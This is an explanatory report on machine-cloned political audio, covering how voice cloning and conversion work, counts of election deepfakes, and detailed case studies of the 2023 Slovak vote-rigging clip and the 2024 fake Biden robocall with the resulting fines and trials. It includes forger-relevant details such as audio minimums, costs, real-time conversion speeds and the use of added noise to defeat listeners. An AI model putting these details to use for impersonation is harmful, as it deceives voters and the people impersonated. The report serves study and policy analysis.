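# How regulators and platforms responded to synthetic political audio

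## What is synthetic political audio, and what counts as a response to it?

Synthetic political audio is machine-generated or machine-altered speech attributed to a political figure. It can be a sound file, a telephone call or the soundtrack of a video. It is usually made by voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to generate speech that imitates them. Two cases made the subject widely known. In September 2023, days before a parliamentary election in Slovakia, audio clips spread in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, an automated call in the voice of President Joe Biden told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Election officials, telephone regulators, courts, social media platforms and companies that sell cloning software have since dealt with such recordings.

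### How voice cloning works

Text-to-speech cloning turns a written script into speech in the target's voice. Voice conversion starts from a recording of somebody else and changes the speaker's voice to the target's while keeping the words.

Text-to-speech cloning once meant training a model on each speaker. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) recounts how a system called SV2TTS then mimicked a new voice from a few seconds of audio, and how later systems cloned voices "zero-shot", with no extra training. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, which the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026. An encoder reduces the sample to 192 numbers that characterise the speaker. The main model uses those numbers and the script to predict fifteen groups of ten codes for each second of speech, and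 a decoder turns the codes into sound. A short sample is enough because the model has already learned how people speak from 6.1 million hours of recordings and needs the sample only to pick out one voice.

On an automatic measure of voice similarity, these clones scored 81 out of 100 against the sample, while a second genuine recording of the same person scored 74. These scores are weak evidence of how similar the voices sound to people. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested clones from Qwen3-TTS, a freely available Chinese model, on three listeners. They heard a genuine meeting recording and a clone of the same words, then picked the one they thought was real. They chose the clone in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on how the model received the sample. A perfect clone would be chosen in 50%, and the best of three other open systems was chosen in 9%. The panel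 was very small, and it could compare the clone with a real recording. A voter can't do that, but may have heard the politician speak for years.

Recordings of politicians' voices are easy to find because politicians speak in public. According to *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-TTS needs three seconds of audio to clone a voice. ElevenLabs, a large commercial provider, sets a minimum of ten seconds in *Instant Voice Cloning* and recommends one to two minutes of clean audio. More than three minutes can make the clone worse. According to ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*, instant cloning costs $6 a month, after a first month at $1. A $22 monthly plan offers a better clone, which requires at least 30 minutes of audio and usually three to six hours of training. Open models are free apart from the computer needed to run them, and Zyphra's runs in real time on a laptop or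 a phone. The open model in *X-Voice* (2026) can make a cloned voice speak 30 languages.

Cloning a voice with ElevenLabs takes little skill. The customer uploads a file, confirms that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice, and clicks "save". In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports found in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of six companies took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Testers easily made clones from publicly accessible audio with those four companies' products, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

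Imitating a politician was never very expensive, though. Princeton University's *WIRED data*, a list of AI uses in elections, compares a faked recording of Barack Obama with hiring a voice actor at $250 an hour. Cloning mostly saves the forger the trouble of finding a good mimic who will take the job.

Voice conversion needs a performer. In *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), software encodes the performer's speech into a compact form, a converter reworks it using a reference recording of the target, and a decoder produces the result. The target can be someone whose voice the model has never processed, and the code is public. Older tools had to be trained on each voice. *Transcription and translation of videos using fine-tuned XLSR Wav2Vec2 on custom dataset* (2024) describes training a free one on about 14 minutes of speech with a professional graphics card. *Generating and Detecting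 Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) reports little gain from using more than five minutes of audio.

Conversion now works in real time. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports a delay of 71 milliseconds for StreamVC, a leading system. The converter in *Zero-VC* (2026) needed about 63 milliseconds to process a second of speech on a server processor, with no graphics card. A forger could therefore hold a conversation in the politician's voice. Conversion also takes its pace and emotion from a human speaker, which text-to-speech tends to lack. Baroudi's listeners noticed that the clones kept a steady pace and sounded flat where a real speaker showed emotion. ElevenLabs says its *Voice changer* preserves whispers, laughs and accents.

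### Why audio differs from video

Fake audio lacks the visual clues, such as a face, that help people check fake video, an expert at the human rights group WITNESS told Nieman Lab. Catching a fake voice often requires knowing the speaker and how they talk, and music, noise or several people talking at once make it harder. Of six high-impact cases from 2023 that the group's response force investigated in depth, four were audio. The error rates of automatic detectors vary greatly with the recording.

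Audio also suits fake leaked conversations, because people don't expect a secretly recorded call to come with pictures or sound clean. The Slovak clips took this form, as did a recording from Indonesia's 2024 presidential campaign in which a party chairman seemed to scold the candidate Anies Baswedan. Surfshark's *Global map* (2025) lists that recording among election deepfakes (machine-made or machine-altered images, videos or recordings of real people). Poor sound quality may even help the forger, since all three of Baroudi's listeners used background and channel sounds to tell real speech from clones, and a forger can add such sounds afterwards.

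How the audio spreads also affects what responses are possible. The German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, tracked election deepfakes around the world and noted in *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* that many spread through WhatsApp groups rather than starting as public posts. A robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded message, leaves no post for a platform to label or delete, and unless a recipient records it, the evidence is gone when the call ends. India's fact-checkers responded to this problem with a WhatsApp tipline, run by the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, to which anyone can forward a suspicious clip, as ThePrint described.

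Fake audio is easy to make and place, and it gives fact-checkers little to work with. These advantages don't prove that it persuades better than fake video. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) argue the opposite in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, because people tend to believe what they can see.

### Three uses of a cloned voice

The first use is deceptive impersonation, in which the maker wants listeners to believe the politician really spoke. The Biden robocall is the standard example.

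In the second, a rival imitates the politician and discloses the imitation, or makes it too absurd to believe. The disclosure can be easy to miss. In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video of an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his own old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny capitals in a corner, and The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) observed that many voters might miss them. Talarico had written those posts, but in Georgia the campaign of the Republican Mike Collins gave the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff invented lines, including "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". In a Reuters report that The Express Tribune carried, the campaign's spokesperson defended such methods as a way around lopsided media coverage.

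In the third use, politicians authorise clones of their own voices, often to address voters in languages they do not speak. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) calls these "auth fakes" and gives the example of an Indian politician's speech dubbed into other languages. Deepfakes of dead politicians are harder to classify, because a party can approve them but the person whose voice is cloned cannot. A deepfake of Muthuvel Karunanidhi, an Indian party leader who died in 2018, appeared at a conference in 2024, and deepfakes of the former dictator Suharto were used to support a candidate in Indonesia.

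Deceptive deepfakes were uncommon in one sample from the 2024 US presidential race. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 deepfakes and found that only 11.6% were both realistic and hostile. About 78% were plainly unrealistic, showing candidates as superheroes or film villains. The result may not carry over to audio, because the sample came from a database that omits recordings without pictures, and a cartoonish image is easier to recognize as a joke than a plain voice recording.

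A clip can also move from one category to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether a synthetic voice deceives depends on whether the audience knows it is synthetic. A labeled clip can lose its label when someone crops the video or forwards only the sound.

### The stages of a response

A full response to a deceptive recording has seven stages, and few cases reach the last.

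| Stage | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone reports the recording to a platform, an official or a fact-checker | |
| Detection | Analysts decide whether it is synthetic | Hours to public debunking |
| Attribution to a tool | Analysts identify the software that generated it | |
| Attribution to a person | Investigators identify who commissioned, made or distributed it | Person identified, or not |
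| Removal or label | A platform deletes, restricts or labels it, or a telephone company blocks the calls | Hours to platform action |
| Penalty | A regulator or court imposes a fine, damages or a sentence | Penalty imposed |
| Collection | The offender pays or serves it | Penalty paid |

Both times are measured from when the recording first circulates, or from the earliest known copy. Measuring from a later point can hide delays. In May 2024, India's election commission told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, so a party could meet the deadline even if a clip had been circulating for a week. A politician's denial often comes before any independent finding, but politicians can also deny genuine recordings, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The time of an independent finding therefore needs to be recorded separately.

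Identifying the tool that made a recording is easily confused with identifying the person responsible. The tool can lead to the person when it belongs to a company with customer accounts, and ElevenLabs says it can trace any audio from its models to the user responsible. A model running on someone's own laptop keeps no such records, so investigators must use other evidence, such as telephone records or payments, and may find the culprit without establishing which software was used.

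The last two rows are separate because a regulator can announce a fine without collecting it. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden robocall $6 million, but that doesn't show whether anyone collected the money.

### How many incidents are on record

The main collections all count deepfakes, or political uses of generative AI in general. None counts audio alone.

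The broadest academic count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It records 215 incidents, including uses such as voter targeting, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Parties and candidates produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth. For 46% no source is known, either because attempts to identify one failed or because nobody tried. The panel worked from media reports, so its finding that 69% of incidents had a harmful role reflects how those reports described them.

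The share of deepfakes that involve audio varies widely between datasets. GMF found AI-generated sound, including soundtracks, in 69% of its 133 deepfakes from 30 countries. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) collected 231 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential race, of which only 24 were audio.

Differences in method explain much of the gap. GMF explains in *Spitting Images* that it counts a whole campaign of similar clips as one entry and includes only those that drew press or fact-checking attention, mostly in English. Postiglione and colleagues counted individual items on social media from May 2024 onwards, so their count could not include the January robocall. One of their three sources was the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database at Purdue University, which Walker and colleagues built without audio-only material to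 keep the first phase manageable. It is the leading academic database in the field, and a test set drawn from it for *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) still held only images and videos. Schonauer (2026) reports in *Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence* that the Purdue group has logged more than 1,000 English-language posts with fake images or videos since the start of 2025.

The most current worldwide figure is the October 2026 count by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software. Gibson (2026), in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*, reports that it found 235 incidents in 46 countries, 87 of them in the United States. Surfshark counted 34 US incidents from January to September 2026, compared with 28 in all of 2024. It counts only incidents reported by news media, so it misses those that journalists did not notice, which probably include voice messages in private groups. It lists 19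 incidents in India across all years, while IPIE found 30 there in 2024 alone, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, though IPIE uses a wider definition. Surfshark's rules also seem to have changed. Its 2025 edition left out countries with fewer than a million people, but the 2026 list includes Malta, so the difference between the two totals is a poor measure of growth.

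Sources do not agree on what counts as one incident. Surfshark counts 16 incidents in South Korea, but reports described at least 129 deepfake videos and images before the country's 2024 legislative election alone. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database files all 129 as a single incident in *Information manipulation actors*. Another entry, *Incident 674*, covers election fakes from more than 50 countries.

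A count of incidents also leaves out the size of the audience. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) measured views of images on X and found that politically harmful deepfakes drew 0.1% of those views. Nobody outside the telephone and messaging companies can make the same calculation for a robocall or a forwarded voice message.

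## What happened when a fake recording appeared two days before Slovakia's 2023 election?

Slovaks elected a new parliament on Saturday 30 September 2023. The main contest was between Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, and Progressive Slovakia, a pro-European liberal party led by Michal Šimečka. In the week of 11 September, the European Commission and the Slovak government met Alphabet, TikTok and Meta in Bratislava and pressed them to put more resources into countering pro-Russian propaganda and disinformation, according to Espreso's *Warning issued to TikTok and Meta over Slovakian election misinformation* (2023). The clip appeared about two weeks later.

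### What the clip contained

The recording lasts two minutes and thirteen seconds and plays over two still photographs, one of Šimečka and one of Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N who has written for years about corruption around Fico. The sound is poor, and subtitles repeat the words.

The International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation that reconstructed the case with the German newspaper taz, published a translated transcript. Tódová's voice mentions four polling stations in Bratislava and asks how many votes "that" will bring in. Šimečka's voice talks about support from Roma settlements, where one community leader has supposedly told him that his people already have practice. The two then discuss paying Tódová through a raffle, with the sum depending on the number of seats won. When she worries about getting caught, he tells her she would get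 probation at most. The conversation ends when someone calls him.

Other fake or imitated voices circulated in the same campaign. In one clip, Šimečka seemed to promise higher taxes on beer. Bloomberg's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) reported that the far-right party Republika ran advertisements in which imitations of Šimečka and President Zuzana Čaputová warned voters against following the progressive "herd". Investigators traced only the vote-rigging clip in detail.

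### From a private account to Facebook

The earliest trace of the clip is the video file. Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, preserves some of a file's metadata, which in this case gives a creation time of 10:04 on Thursday 28 September. Video files commonly store this time in Coordinated Universal Time, so the local time in Bratislava may have been 12:04. The metadata also dates only the video, and the sound could be older.

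At 12:05 Štefan Harabin posted the clip on his public Telegram channel, which had more than 10,000 followers. Harabin is a former president of the Supreme Court and former justice minister who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the clip for the Ján Kuciak Investigative Centre, a Slovak journalism organisation, and found that Harabin had forwarded it from an account named "Gabika Ha". Because that account was private, she could not see when the clip had arrived there or whether it had come from elsewhere. Harabin's copy drew more than 13,000 views and almost 500 shares.

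The clip reached a much larger audience on Facebook. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament who had visited Russian-occupied Crimea in 2018, posted it at 15:05 and shared it from two personal accounts. He wrote that if the recording was real, which he did not doubt, Progressive Slovakia was finished. His posts drew about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. By about 16:00 the clip was also spreading on TikTok and in chain emails, some of which included a transcript.

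Robert Barca, who checks facts on Slovak Facebook for the news agency AFP, put the clip's total at more than 100,000 views, plus about 30,000 for a single Instagram post. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) gives similar numbers for how many people saw or heard the clip, but a view count can include the same person several times, and it leaves out emails and private groups. Daniel Milo, who led the interior ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats (a unit that deals with disinformation and other covert foreign pressure), told The Dial that his staff had caught "just the tip of the iceberg".

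Most of the thousands of shares went through personal profiles, which researchers could not search. Kőváry Sólymos looked for posts from the last week of September using CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that covered public pages, public groups and verified profiles. She found 13 posts that shared the clip and eight that debunked it. Some pages may also have deleted the clip after users complained, which would have lowered her count.

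### Denials and fact-checks

Tódová learned of the clip at about 15:20, when a Facebook user sent her a link. She thought it was too ridiculous for anyone to believe until friends told her about university-educated colleagues who did. Denník N reported the video to the police and at 15:58 published a short statement that it was a hoax. Šimečka denied it on X. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) reported that he called it colossal nonsense and accused his opponents of making "another fake video with an artificial intelligence voice".

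Barca began AFP's check at 15:45. Meta pays AFP to check facts on its platforms, but it was Barca's expert contacts, not Meta, who alerted him. He told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI-generated audio. Instead, he consulted specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats, and marked the passages where the intonation and melody sounded unnatural. AFP published the result at 21:51, about six hours after he started.

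According to Bloomberg, several of the experts concluded that an AI tool trained on real samples of the two voices had produced the audio. AFP wrote that no tool could yet identify AI content with absolute certainty, but that the recording had several anomalies and the voices were not natural.

This analysis was done by ear, and odd pauses or flat intonation can also come from a bad recording or from splicing genuine speech. The conclusion that the conversation was fake is still well supported. Both supposed speakers denied it. Milo's centre judged the recording artificial based on signs including the speakers' unnatural tempo, and Slovakia's media regulator, the Council for Media Services, reached the same conclusion. The Dial describes the regulator's finding as independent. AFP's finding may be less independent, since Barca had consulted hybrid-threat specialists, but none of these checks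 contradicted another.

Nobody identified the software used to make the recording. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech investigative outlet investigace.cz, was confident that the video was fake but said it was impossible to tell how it was made. He named two possibilities, which correspond roughly to voice conversion and text-to-speech. The Dial instead describes the clip as pieced together from existing recordings and edited with AI, but cites no forensic evidence.

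### When the platforms acted

The Council for Media Services and Milo's centre were both about a year and a half old. Roughly three hours after the clip appeared, the Council wrote to the operators of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok. After consulting Milo, it asked them to block the clip or label it as fake.

TikTok responded first, probably later than "in the early afternoon," the time The Dial gives. Three hours after Harabin's post was already past 15:00, and the International Press Institute's timeline has the clip spreading on TikTok at 16:00.

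Accounts of Meta's response conflict more seriously. The Dial reports that Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening. Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) says that Meta did not answer a request to remove the clip and that Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only video.

Meta did act that night. Kőváry Sólymos found that Facebook flagged the video as false on 28 September, after AFP's analysis. According to The Dial, AFP marked specific posts in an internal system and attached a link to its article. The label did not remove the posts, and Marček's copy was still on his profile when Kőváry Sólymos published her investigation on 8 November. Somebody who had asked Meta to delete the clip could therefore have received no answer and seen it stay up, even though Meta was labelling or blocking other copies.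 Women Press Freedom does not say who made the request or when, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

Meta's action was also incomplete. On Friday 29 September Bloomberg found several copies on social media without a warning label. Milo's centre published a report on 17 October that called the platforms' response to its notifications slow and ineffective. Its example was a video that had been reported to Meta 48 times, and Meta dealt with barely more than half of those reports, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, Slovakian centre for combating hybrid threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures* (2023). Agence Europe does not identify the video, so it may not be the Tódová clip.

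Meta's response also depended on who posted a fake. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that fact-checkers did not review posts by political parties, because Meta did not want to keep a politician's speech from its audience. Republika's advertisements were still on Facebook and Instagram that Friday. AFP could check posts by Marček, a former member of parliament who used personal accounts.

Telegram left the clip up and did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation attacks for Progressive Slovakia, told the International Press Institute that a video blocked on one platform kept circulating on another. He said the damage is done within a few hours but the reaction takes days.

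### What the silence period stopped

Slovak law bans campaigning and opinion polls in the 48 hours before an election. During this silence period, the media may not report on the election and politicians may not comment on it publicly. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call the rule a remnant from the era of legacy media. When a few newspapers, broadcasters and parties control most of what voters hear about an election, such a ban can give them a quiet period before they vote.

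On 28 September the ban mainly hindered officials. The Dial reports that authorities could say only that the recording concerned the chairman of one of the parties. At 16:41 the police announced on Facebook that they had intercepted manipulative videos and audio recordings connected with the election. They did not identify the clip, so someone who had just heard it could not tell that the warning applied to it.

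The Dial goes too far in saying that the media also could not publish specific statements about the deepfake. Denník N called the video a hoax at 15:58. AFP published its full analysis that evening, and at 22:47 Denník N published a longer article that included a statement from the interior ministry. Perhaps the two outlets treated a forgery as separate from the campaign.

The ban still limited what voters learned. If The Dial's chronology is right, the media regulator had concluded by about 15:00 that the recording was a forgery, almost seven hours before AFP published. It told the platforms, but the public got only the vague police warning. The ban also covered all of Friday, when television news could otherwise have reported AFP's finding at length. AFP's own delay was not due to the ban, since Barca needed those six hours to consult experts.

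Hardly any of this affected the people spreading the clip. They used personal profiles, a private Telegram account and email, so regulators had no editor or broadcaster to call. Marček's post may well have counted as campaigning, but when Kőváry Sólymos asked him whether he saw a problem with sharing the clip during the moratorium, he did not answer. A penalty after the election could not have undone the clip's spread.

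Foreign broadcasters were also beyond the reach of Slovak regulators. On the Friday evening, the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 aired a report from Slovakia in which Harabin said there were many signs that the vote was rigged. Its correspondent mentioned on air that it was a day of silence in Slovakia.

### Who made it, and who only shared it

Harabin and Marček spread the clip on their own accounts. Harabin first told Kőváry Sólymos that he did not remember sharing anything like it. His spokesman later told taz that posting it had been a "private decision".

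There is good evidence that somebody close to Harabin ran the "Gabika Ha" account. He had forwarded its posts 27 times since July 2021. Some were photographs of him meeting supporters at a festival on 9 September, and whoever posted them seems to have accompanied him all day. Gabika is short for Gabriela, his wife's name. When Kőváry Sólymos asked him whether the account was hers, he hung up.

Even if this account was the first to post the clip, that would not identify the forger. The interior ministry's reconstruction found no earlier appearance on Telegram, but the account could have received the clip from a private group, by email or as a file. Šlerka said that researchers can trace a post back to a Telegram group but no further when it comes from a hidden personal profile.

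The case for Russian involvement depends on timing and theme. On the same Thursday, Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused the United States of using "pressure, blackmail, intimidation and bribery" to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia. The state news agency RIA Novosti published the statement at 11:43 Moscow time. This was 10:43 in Bratislava, which was one hour behind Moscow in September, although the International Press Institute gives both 9:43 and 10:43.

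RIA Novosti's timestamp puts Naryshkin's statement more than an hour before Harabin's post, so The Dial is wrong to say that Naryshkin referred to the recording two hours after Harabin shared it. It is uncertain whether the statement also came before the clip itself, because that depends on which clock the file's metadata used.

Milo saw similarities between the clip and the Russian statement but told Denník N that his centre could not prove a connection. His working hypothesis was that Russia was involved. He told The Dial, "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it."

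A Slovak forger could easily have chosen the same story. In a survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory, up to 54% of Slovak voters feared election fraud, and Smer and Republika had both campaigned on the subject. Making the clip did not require a state's resources either. Rolf Fredheim of the research group Reset told Bloomberg that ordinary people could already use voice-cloning tools.

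Harabin's television interview adds little to the case. In the International Press Institute's transcript, he alleges manipulation through the statistics office, which had a contract with the Slovak security company ESET, and claims that ESET works with the CIA, an accusation ESET had rejected years earlier. The transcript contains nothing about Šimečka buying Roma votes or about the recording. The institute nevertheless concludes that the case shows how Russia conducts its information war against the West. Its evidence shows that pro-Russian politicians spread the clip and that Russian state media pushed a related story, but not that Russia made the clip. The institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, by Kőváry Sólymos, states more cautiously that the motive may never be known unless Slovak law enforcement finds the source.

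### The police file

Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and infringement of rights, with help from Safe.Journalism.SK, a project that supports journalists under attack. In early January 2024 the prosecutor's office refused to open an investigation. Tódová told the International Press Institute that the office had seen no recognisable criminal offence.

The refusal did not last, as Women Press Freedom reports that the prosecutor was investigating the case by 6 March 2024, when Tódová testified. Neither organisation explains what changed in those two months. The maker of the recording was still unknown then.

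Telegram's records on "Gabika Ha", such as the telephone number used to register the account, might identify its owner. Investigators would then have to establish where the owner got the file. A case against the people who shared the clip would not require tracing its source, but it would probably depend on whether they knew it was fake. De Nadal and Jančárik describe the difficulty of proving this as a counterpart to the liar's dividend. A politician can present a deepfake as genuine and claim to believe in it, much as Marček did when he wrote that he had no doubt.

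### The case on the measures of a response

The delays in the table start from Harabin's post at 12:05, the earliest copy with a known publication time. The "Gabika Ha" account had the clip earlier, so the true delays are somewhat longer.

| Stage | Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A Facebook user alerted Tódová at about 15:20 | About 3 hours 15 minutes |
| Detection | Denník N called it a hoax at 15:58; AFP published an independent finding at 21:51 | 3 hours 53 minutes to the newspaper's denial; 9 hours 46 minutes to AFP's finding |
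| Attribution to a tool | Experts suspected an AI tool but could not name one | Not identified |
| Attribution to a person | Harabin and Marček shared it openly | Two distributors known the same day; maker unknown in March 2024 |
| Removal or label | TikTok acted that afternoon and Meta late that evening; Telegram left the clip up | Hour uncertain for TikTok; about 10 hours for Meta's label |
| Penalty | The prosecutor first refused the case, then investigated | None by March 2024 |
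| Collection | There was no penalty to collect | |

AFP's time is shorter, at 6 hours 46 minutes, if counted from Marček's post, the one that reached a mass audience. But Harabin, a well-known politician, had posted the clip on his public channel three hours earlier, and nobody at AFP, Denník N or Meta is on record as having noticed it there.

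## How was the fake Biden robocall traced, and which penalties held?

The fake Biden call went out on the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. In Slovakia, the trail ended at a private Telegram account, but the New Hampshire recording had passed through companies that keep customer records. The authorities identified the man behind it within 17 days, though getting him to pay has proved much harder.

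### Making the call

At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire out of its traditional early place in the primary calendar. He kept his name off the state's ballot and did not campaign there, but he won the primary on write-in votes (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*).

Steve Kramer, the consultant who organised the call, claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. One of his clients was Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden. Kramer said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the call, and the campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

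The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of the preparations, drawing on emails, text messages, payment records and a recorded interview with Kramer. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to prepare a call to about 25,000 numbers for Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through Venmo.

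The message imitated Biden's voice and used the word "malarkey", which Kramer considered Biden's signature catchphrase, but it never gave Biden's name. It said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again, and that a Democrat's vote made a difference in November, "not this Tuesday".

Kramer also wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call. He found Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, listed as treasurer in the federal election filings of the group running the Biden write-in campaign, and he told Voice Broadcasting to display her personal mobile number. Voice Broadcasting then suggested a closing sentence in a different voice, telling people to press two or call that number if they wanted no more calls.

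Kramer had told the company to start dialling at 6:15 p.m. At about 6:17 a man rang Sullivan to ask about a political call he thought he had just received from her. She ignored it at first, but by eight o'clock she had received calls from ten more unfamiliar numbers, so she left her dinner and went home to deal with the problem.

By then Voice Broadcasting had finished calling. It had placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. Kramer had ordered about 25,000. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) in a later lawsuit gives the plaintiffs' figure of 13,235, which seems to come from a telephone company's answer to an FCC subpoena and which the FCC never verified. Kramer himself spoke of 5,000 people. The 9,581 figure is the best supported because it comes from the company whose equipment made the calls, but it counts only calls placed, and nobody has established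 how many people listened to the message.

### Following the call backwards

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because he had spoofed the number, but spoofing changes only the number the recipient sees. Each telephone company on the route still knows which customer or carrier handed it the call, and traceback works by asking them in turn. The FCC has assigned this job to the Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom runs.

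Sullivan emailed the state attorney general's office at 9:11 on Monday morning, about 15 hours after the first call. The White House press secretary confirmed that day that the call was fake. Detection was quick and needed no forensic analysis because Biden could deny the message, which made no sense coming from him.

By 31 January the Traceback Group had told the FCC that Lingo Telecom was the first telephone company to carry some of the calls, and that Lingo had received them from Life Corporation. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all other US telephone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. The same day, the New Hampshire attorney general and a task force of state attorneys general sent their own demands to Life.

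In answers dated 7 February to an FCC subpoena, Life identified Voice Broadcasting, an affiliate under the same ownership, as the company that had used its equipment, and Kramer as the client. The public did not learn Kramer's name until 23 February, when the magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him. Kramer took responsibility two or three days later.

Call records had already established the route before the magician's disclosure, so the disclosure mattered less to the investigation than the press coverage might suggest. The records later let FCC staff check that individual calls had displayed Sullivan's number. The subpoena to Life produced Kramer's emails with the voter list, the calling times and the number to display, which showed that he had chosen all three himself.

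The magician added evidence about Kramer's state of mind. On the Monday morning Kramer had sent him a link to a news article about the call with the message "shhhhhhh", and he had also asked him to delete their emails. The magician also named ElevenLabs as the source of the voice, which agreed with an acoustic match by the voice-security company Pindrop, though investigators did not need to know the tool to find Kramer.

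All the companies that carried the calls were in the United States and responded to the authorities' requests. A caller who entered the network through an uncooperative foreign carrier would have been harder to find. Voice messages forwarded between private accounts leave no similar chain of companies with billing records.

Regulators, prosecutors and voters then pursued Kramer and the companies separately.

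| Proceeding | Against | Result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, false caller ID | Kramer | $6 million forfeiture order, September 2024 | Unpaid; no court has ordered payment |
| FCC, caller ID verification | Lingo | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | Agreed, with compliance terms |
| State criminal trial | Kramer | Acquitted on all 22 counts, June 2025 | Closed |
| Voters' lawsuit | Lingo | Claims dropped after a settlement, March 2025 | Closed |
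| Voters' lawsuit | Life and Voice Broadcasting | Consent judgment without damages, May 2025 | In force |
| Voters' lawsuit | Kramer | $22,500 and an injunction, November 2025 | Injunction in force; Kramer refused to pay |

### The fine for a false number

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading information in order to defraud someone, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on what the caller says, so the fake Biden recording would not have broken this law if Kramer had displayed his own number.

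The FCC set a base fine of $1,000 per call, as it had in earlier mass-spoofing cases, and doubled it to $2,000 because it found Kramer's conduct intentional, egregious and harmful. Staff had verified the false number on a sample of 3,000 calls, so the total was $6 million. At the same rate, a fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million, and the legal maximum was $14,067 per call. The commissioners said that checking every call takes time and that a fine based on the sample was large enough to punish and deter.

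Most of the order is about intent. The FCC took the ordinary legal definition of fraud and left out the requirement that somebody act on the lie, because the Act punishes the attempt. That spared it from having to find a voter who stayed at home. It then identified three falsehoods:

- Biden had recorded the message.
- Someone who voted in the primary could not vote in November.
- Calling the displayed number would take a person off the list.

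Kramer knew each was untrue because he had planned the operation. The second falsehood takes some interpretation, because the script asked people to "save" their vote without stating outright that they had only one. Many listeners would still have understood it that way.

The finding about Sullivan is better supported. The FCC has long treated the many return calls that the owner of a spoofed number receives as a separate harm. Kramer told investigators that he picked her number deliberately and expected her to "blow it up".

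Kramer has always said that he wanted to warn the country about AI. He testified that the call was a New Year's resolution and "my one good deed this year". Some evidence fits this account. He chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts, as someone seeking publicity would.

But he kept quiet for a month, asked for emails to be deleted and confessed only after the magician had named him. The timing also weakens his account, because according to the federal court's summary of the case, he asked the magician about a Biden clone in November 2023, before any New Year's resolution. He could have had both motives, since a demonstration of this kind only works if it deceives people. The harm to Sullivan does not depend on why he did it.

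Kramer acknowledged receiving the FCC's notice of the proposed fine in May 2024 but never replied to its substance. The commissioners adopted the order imposing the fine on 26 September 2024 over the dissent of Nathan Simington, a Republican.

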